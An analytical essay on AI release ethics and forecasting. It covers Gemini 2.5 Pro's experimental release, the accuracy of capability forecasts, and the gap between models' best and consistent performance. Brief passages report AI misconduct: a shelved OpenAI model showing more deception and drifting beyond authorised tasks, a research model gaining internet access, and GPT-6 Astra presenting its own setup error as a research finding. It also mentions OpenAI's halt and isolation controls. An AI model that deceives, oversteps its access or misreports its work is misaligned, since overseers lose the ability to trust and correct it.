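
### Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experiment on the public

If a company calls its release an experiment, others can judge it as one. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel observes that people can't fully know the risks and benefits of a new technology before society uses it, so introducing it is an experiment whether or not anyone says so. He adapts the principles of medical research ethics into 16 conditions for an acceptable experiment. The table applies eight of these conditions to the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental.

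| Condition | What Google did | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| There is no other reasonable way to learn about the risks | It ran its own tests first, but it could have tried the model on a smaller public | Partly met |
| The experimenter contains the risks | It kept the model on its own servers and used safety filters, but let anyone use it | Partly met |
| The experiment grows gradually | It extended the model to all free users within days | Not met |
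| The experimenter monitors the results | It collected feedback, which outsiders couldn't see | Hard to judge |
| The experimenter is able and willing to stop | It could withdraw the model quickly, but Doshi named no finding that would make it do so | Able, but willingness unknown |
| Participants know what they are taking part in | It told users that the model was experimental, but published no safety results for 22 days | Barely met |
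| Participants can withdraw | Users could switch to another model, but potential victims of misuse could not opt out | Met for users only |
| A democratically legitimate body approves | It gave the model to the British institute after release, and no public body had to approve it | Not met |

Google best met the conditions that are easy for online software, such as being able to stop the release, and did worst at expanding the release gradually, which separates a staged release from an ordinary launch. Doshi had described experimental releases as limited, and a limited release would have been a good reason to delay the full report. But when she gave this explanation, the model was no longer limited in any obvious sense.

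The tests that Google had not yet reported concerned dangers such as hacking, whose victims would probably never have used Gemini and so would not have consented to the risk. In such cases, van de Poel's conditions on containment and public approval matter more.

A fair objection to using these standards is that Van de Poel wrote for technologies people have little experience with, while hundreds of millions of people had used chatbots for two years by 2025. Having a public body approve every improved version would also slow useful products for little gain. These are good reasons to apply the demanding conditions only to models with new and dangerous abilities, but companies should still meet the easier ones. Google could have published its test results on the first day and kept the model to a smaller group for a few weeks, with little loss apart from whatever competitors might have gained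 in the meantime.

### When "unfinished" means "not yet"

Early status can also lead a company to withhold a system from the public. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and difficulty keeping to authorised tasks. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026).

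OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's faults, although it could have released it as a research preview with a warning and treated users' complaints as feedback. Waiting put the company at a disadvantage in a close race with Anthropic and Google, so the delay is stronger evidence of commitment than a promise on a website.

OpenAI also restricts who may use a model before its public release. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company says it requires a review before its own staff can use a research model, and another before the model is released. It has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough. Widening access only after a review is close to van de Poel's condition of gradual growth. It is almost the reverse of what happened with Gemini 2.5 Pro, where early status came with fewer obligations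 and a very large audience.

The review before staff use matters because a model can cause trouble before it is released. In the same document, OpenAI reports that it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. A promise that takes effect only at "public release" would not have applied to that model. OpenAI writes that it has since cut frontier training off from the live internet, and that a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

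OpenAI still sets these standards and decides whether a model has met them. It loosened its framework in 2025 and could do so again, especially if delays become expensive. It says the stricter requirements are already slowing its releases. Outsiders would need to see the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, and how GPT-6.2 Astra scored on it, to tell whether OpenAI repaired its model or relaxed its test.

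## Whether the framing distorts forecasts of AI capability

Anyone who asks the public to tolerate a faulty AI system because it will soon improve is making a forecast. People have good reason to discount it if such forecasts usually fail, but developers have earned some patience if they usually come true. Even a correct forecast may be a poor answer to someone the system has harmed.

Talk about the future could distort forecasts in four ways. Promises may lead people to expect new abilities too early. "Early stage" labels may have the opposite effect, because people who keep hearing about a system's faults may underrate its successors. Forecasts can attract money that helps them come true. And a forecaster who misses a vague target can redefine it.

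These effects are easy to confuse. If promises make one group too hopeful and talk of faults makes another too sceptical, the average of all their forecasts could be accurate even though few people were right. A forecast that comes true because investors believed it is weak evidence that the forecaster understood the technology. Nobody can calculate a forecast's error if its target is undefined.

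### How to measure the error

For a forecast with a date, the simplest measure is the *signed error*:

signed error = actual date − predicted date

A positive error means the event came later than predicted, so the forecaster was too optimistic about the speed of progress, and a negative error means it came sooner.

METR, for example, measures how long a software task a model can complete, counting the time a skilled person would need for it. Most members of LEAP, a panel of experts and experienced forecasters, expected models to manage three-hour tasks with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026. They did so in April, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*:

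April 2026 − December 2026 = −8 months

The result of a larger count depends heavily on which forecasts it includes. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. AI did it in 2026, so the error is −28 years. Scoring only the forecasts already due would exclude this one until 2054 but include every failed prediction for 2020. That method omits many of the largest errors from forecasts that were too cautious, which makes forecasters look more optimistic than they were.

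Counting only events that have already happened understates how late forecasts run, because it leaves out promises that are still unfulfilled. A fair count would include every forecast made in a given period and record each overdue one as late by at least the time since its target date. Few records of AI forecasts are that complete. People collect the famous misses or the famous successes, so their collections reflect what they were looking for.

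### Musk's self-driving dates

Elon Musk's predictions about self-driving cars are the best-known forecasts that proved too optimistic. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, notes that Musk called self-driving almost a solved problem in 2015 and later had to qualify such claims repeatedly. In December 2015 he told Fortune to expect complete autonomy in about two years. In October 2016 he said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, a trip that later figured in the customers' lawsuit. In April 2019 he told investors that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020.

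Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, using a small fleet with an employee supervising in each car. Even if that service counts as the arrival of robotaxis, it came about 4.5 years later than forecast, and the error is larger if the forecast is judged by the arrival of a million robotaxis.

All three predictions put the event between one and two years away. That pattern is better evidence of bias than any single miss, because a forecaster who learned from the first miss would have allowed more time in the next prediction. Musk may have believed his predictions, but he also had plenty to gain from an early date, since customers were paying thousands of dollars for the feature in advance.

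A more modest forecast than Musk's, such as a few driverless taxis by 2020, would have been right. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix, Arizona, in October of that year. Critics of hype can also err by understating progress. In a 2024 warning against hype, Thais wrote that only a handful of prototypes had been tested on public roads and that safe, reliable autonomous vehicles were still beyond the immediate horizon, although Waymo was by then selling rides in several cities.

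Thais defines hype as a claim about AI that lacks proper empirical or theoretical support. By that definition, a forecast made without good grounds is hype even if it comes true. The signed error measures only how the forecast turned out, so a lucky guess and a careful forecast can have the same error.

### METR's developer trial

People who aren't selling AI can also expect too much of it. METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI tools.

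The programmers expected the AI tools to cut their working time by 24 per cent, but they took 19 per cent longer with the tools. After finishing, they still believed that AI had cut their working time by 20 per cent. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a cut of nearly 40 per cent.

The trial covered a small number of experts using early 2025 tools on code they already understood. METR started a second trial later that year and reported on it in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial finished tasks about 18 per cent faster with AI, and new recruits about 4 per cent faster, but both estimates were uncertain enough that there may have been no gain. Many programmers had also withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which made the results less reliable and led METR to think that the true gain was probably larger.

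So the original forecast was wrong about the tools the programmers were using, but may have been roughly right about the tools available about a year later. Anyone who planned a project around it in early 2025 would still have missed the deadline.

### The forecasting tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for 169 people. Some were *superforecasters*, who have an unusually good record of predicting world events, and others were experts in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 of the tournament's questions had answers by the middle of 2025.

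Both groups had underestimated AI, and the superforecasters had done so by more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, an exam in many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
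| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Events with a 10 per cent chance happen about one time in ten, so giving a low probability to something that then happens isn't necessarily a mistake. Four in a row would be very unlikely if the questions were independent, but language models were improving at all of these tasks for the same reasons. The results in the table are therefore closer to one large surprise than to four.

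In the same tournament, the forecasters expected too much of green technology, so they weren't pessimists about technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters' median prediction was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines for capturing carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000.

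On these questions, the experts were more optimistic about their own field than the superforecasters were. This made the AI experts more accurate than the superforecasters and the climate experts less accurate. Over all the resolved questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. A good record of forecasting AI since 2022 may therefore reflect either an understanding of AI or optimism about new technology in general.

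### Surveys of AI researchers

AI researchers have also moved their forecasts earlier. The research group AI Impacts has asked researchers who publish at leading conferences when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2061 in 2016 and 2060 in 2022, then fell to 2047 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT.

A revision of 13 years within about a year suggests that the earlier respondents underestimated what was coming. It doesn't prove this, because the event hasn't happened, the new date could also be wrong, and the surveys had somewhat different respondents. The mathematics question from December 2024 is more useful because the answer is now known. The forecast was wrong by almost three decades, which was clear only two years after the survey.

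Todd's own formal forecasts, made in 2025, were higher than most. He predicted that AI would solve 32 per cent of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had solved 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. Forecasts of revenue were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning $90 billion a year between them by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. But Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on national output or employment.

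### What happened in mathematics

Almost nobody foresaw AI's results in mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of open problems. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Tim Santens wrote that he had thought one of the results was "complete science fiction". On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models, settled the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

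djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had been settled. The figure for the previous six months was 32, more than for the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a full year was four. Nor had AI simply picked off conjectures that a single counterexample could refute. Counterexamples made up a fifth of its results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

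djbinder recalls that a few years earlier, people were mocking the best language models because they couldn't reliably multiply numbers. Talk about such faults may be part of why forecasters underrated AI, but these studies can't show that because none of them varied what forecasters had heard about AI's faults.

Todd gives two other reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread early scores on hard tests, where a rise from 2 to 4 per cent can look like a gain of only two points. He came to think of it as a doubling, the same size of step as going from 10 to 20 per cent. Starting from 4 per cent, adding two points each year gives 10 per cent after three years, while doubling each year gives 32 per cent. A forecaster could make this mistake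 without having heard AI described as "early stage".

### Forecasters with something to gain

Testing whether commercial interest biases AI forecasts requires comparing people who gain from an optimistic forecast with people who know as much but gain nothing. Comparing optimists with sceptics can't show this bias, and no known study of AI forecasts makes the required comparison properly.

AI companies and researchers have a motive to exaggerate. Thais notes that private investment in AI reached about $93.5 billion in 2022, 18 times the 2013 level, and argues that investors who want quick returns encourage researchers to overstate how fast and how original their work is. The Chinese company Baidu was caught cheating on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, to advertise better results. But these examples mostly concern companies' claims about existing systems, and a company could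 exaggerate those while still forecasting future capabilities accurately.

Todd's scoring of forecasts comes closest to a test. He finds that over the 18 months to October 2026, the leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. What they said would happen in six months took between six and 18. Researchers were too cautious, and superforecasters and the general public were even more so. The company leaders had the largest financial interest and the smallest errors, though they were the only group to err on the optimistic side. Their confidence fits MacKenzie's certainty trough, but in this period their forecasts were more accurate than the researchers'.

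There are several reasons to be cautious about this result. Todd chose which forecasts to score, and he had published an article in March 2025 arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so a finding that the optimists did best also reflects well on him. Company leaders see models before the public does, which would help their forecasts even if their interests biased them. Progress was also unusually fast during this period, which favors anyone who habitually predicts early dates. The same habit would have produced bad forecasts about robotaxis in 2019.

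Sceptics can have a stake too. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, predicted progress in mathematics of roughly the kind that followed, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called the forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt has money in technology, and Marcus has a reputation for doubting it. These interests don't establish who was right, so the forecasts themselves have to be scored.

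A better study would ask employees of several AI companies to forecast both their own company's products and their rivals'. If financial interest causes the error, employees should predict earlier dates for their own products than for rivals', and the difference should be larger among those who own more shares. The researchers would also need to collect the forecasts privately and pay for accuracy. Otherwise they would measure what employees are willing to say in public, which matters for accountability but may differ from what they believe.

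METR's trial already shows that commercial interest isn't necessary. The programmers weren't selling AI tools, and they overestimated the tools even after using them.

### Forecasts that bring in money

A forecast may prove accurate partly because it influenced the outcome. Suppose a company predicts in 2023 that a model will pass a test by 2026, and investors who believe the prediction pay for the necessary computers. If the model passes in 2026, the signed error is zero. Without the investors, the model might not have passed until 2030, but there is no way to check.

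Belsunces Gonçalves argues that if a technology's uses are open-ended, many kinds of investors can imagine a benefit, and promoters can adjust the promise after a disappointment. Promoters of a treatment for one disease can't adjust their promise in this way. He points out that OpenAI raised what was then the largest funding round for a private technology company while the meaning of AGI was still in dispute.

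Investment has very probably sped up AI, because training a large model takes enormous and expensive computing power. But while investors who believe in a technology can fund an attempt to build it, the result still depends on whether the technology works. Investors spent heavily on self-driving cars for years, and Musk's dates still didn't come true. The green technologies in the tournament also had eager backers.

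AI company leaders helped bring about the progress they forecast by raising money, spending it and choosing what to build. This complicates any praise they might claim for accurate forecasts. Their accuracy shows that they could deliver something close to what they had promised, which is useful to know when they make the next promise, but it doesn't show that progress would have been as fast whatever people believed or did.

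### Targets that can move

Some forecasts can't be scored. The 2026 edition of the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends with nine predictions for the next 12 months. The last is "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will score it a year from now, since the report doesn't define AGI.

Benaich scores his own predictions each year and counts one with several conditions as correct only if all of them are met. By that rule, two of the previous year's ten predictions were right, five partly right and three wrong. But the rule can't be applied to "AGI 2027", which has no conditions. The LEAP panel defines AGI as a system that outperforms the top 10 per cent of experts at 90 per cent of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. Its median date is 2050. The two forecasts are 23 years apart, but because only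 the panel's has a definition, it is impossible to say how much they disagree.

The wording of a question can affect a forecast more than any plausible bias. In the 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about automating every *occupation*, the median was 2116. These dates are 69 years apart, although they should be close because an occupation is a collection of tasks. A company that missed a target defined by tasks could switch to one defined by occupations and gain decades.

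Forecasts can be hard to score even when the forecaster is fairly consistent, as those of Google DeepMind's Shane Legg show. In 2011 he put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50 per cent. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* reports that on 25 November 2026 he put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 per cent, with a provisional estimate of 65 per cent.

Legg's predicted date has hardly moved in 15 years, while Musk's kept moving later as it approached and the date in the researchers' survey moved more than a decade earlier. Legg also has a large professional interest in AGI, so his record is a counterexample to the idea that such people always promise it in a couple of years. He predicted it would take 17 years when his company was new and needed investors.

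How much credit he deserves depends on how one scores a probability. A common method, the *Brier score*, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better:

- A forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25 whatever happens, because (0.5 − 1)² and (0.5 − 0)² are equal.
- A forecast of 65 per cent scores 0.12 if the event happens and 0.42 if it doesn't.

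The 2011 forecast was still informative because it gave a much earlier date than most researchers did. Legg risks a worse score with the 2026 forecast, and he will know the result in about 13 months if people can agree on it, which they may not. "Minimal AGI" sounds like a lower standard than the AGI of 2011, and a system that arrived in mid-2028 would be too late for the new forecast but arguably in time for the old one. Someone should settle the definition and the deadline now, while nobody knows which reading will favour him.

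### Doing something once and doing it every time

Capability forecasts are usually about the best a model can do. People who rely on a deployed system care more about how often it goes wrong, and a model can still fail often after its best performance has improved greatly.

OpenAI, for example, gave its model about 4,000 open mathematics problems, and the model produced results on 372 (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*). Of these results, 63 per cent were full solutions and another 27 per cent settled special cases. The model therefore fully solved about 234 problems, or about 6 per cent of those posed. OpenAI withdrew three proofs within days and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

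A 6 per cent success rate is remarkable for problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. The failures are tolerable in practice because a failed proof does little damage. Mathematicians can check a proof, and 42 per cent of the results came with a computer-verified version. A café owner who asks a chatbot whether she may keep part of the staff's tips has no such program to check the answer, and she is asking because she doesn't know it herself.

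Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested how reliably 18 models answer questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered between 96 and 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 per cent when they had to be right on repeated attempts and on all the variants. Each could solve at least one version of every problem, so the failures came from inconsistency rather than a lack of ability.

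A score of 97 per cent sounds nearly perfect, but over a million questions the remaining 3 per cent adds up:

0.03 × 1,000,000 = 30,000 wrong answers

New York's chatbot was receiving 36 questions a day in the summer of 2025, so the same error rate would give about one wrong answer a day. The city could have had someone read the answers and correct the wrong ones, which no company can do for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

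Kelly and colleagues kept a question in the exam only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in a trial, so the 3 per cent isn't an everyday error rate. Ordinary questions may be easier for models, and questions about employment law may be harder. Even a tenth of that rate would mean 3,000 errors in a million answers, and an error about medicines matters more than one about coffee mugs.

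Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and giving a model more time to reason helped much less with these than with text. A promise that the next version will reason for longer is therefore more credible for some faults than for others. The gap between what a model could do at its best and what it did every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points, and the models tested included smaller, cheaper ones. A business that buys one of these smaller models for customer service gets little benefit from the records that the largest models are setting.

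### AI at ordinary work

Tests of paid work show the same mixture of fast progress and frequent failure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave models some of its own regular tasks and graded the results by the standard it applies to its staff. In its October 2026 round, the leading models met 65 per cent of the requirements. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) still counts this as failure because if an employee had handed in any of the work, a colleague would have rejected it or sent it back. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the text limit too low for the models it was studying to finish, so 22 per cent of the runs gave no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models.

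In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including newer ones. None of the six met the staff standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark results. A customer who had chosen between these two by their benchmark scores would have expected them to do about equally well.

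Part of that last result comes from how Epoch chooses its tasks. Once an earlier Claude model could draw an acceptable basic chart on most first attempts, Epoch removed the task from the test and began using AI for it. If the researchers drop each task that AI masters, the models will keep failing the remaining tasks, however good they become. The test is therefore better for identifying work at Epoch that AI can't yet do than for measuring how much of that work there is.

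The Remote Labor Index avoids this difficulty by using a wider set of real freelance projects, from architecture to animation. Human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the result. At the index's launch, the best AI system succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8 per cent. This sixfold increase supports forecasts of rapid progress, but a client who relied on such a forecast to hand over a project would still have received unacceptable work about five times out of six.

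### What a correct forecast can excuse

Suppose New York's officials had predicted in March 2024 that within three years AI would solve problems that had defeated mathematicians for generations. Most experts would have thought the prediction absurd, but it would have been correct. An employer who took a cut of the waiters' tips that month on the chatbot's advice would still have broken the law, and the waiters would still have been short of money. A correct forecast of what later models could do does not answer the complaint, which is about the answers this chatbot gave people at the time and whether the city had good enough reason to let it give them.

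A confident forecast can weaken the case for an early release. If a developer really expects a far more reliable version in six months, the public loses only six months by waiting, and the developer has to explain why people should bear the current version's errors in the meantime. Apart from the need to learn from real use, the best explanation may be that the current version is already better than any alternative available to its users.
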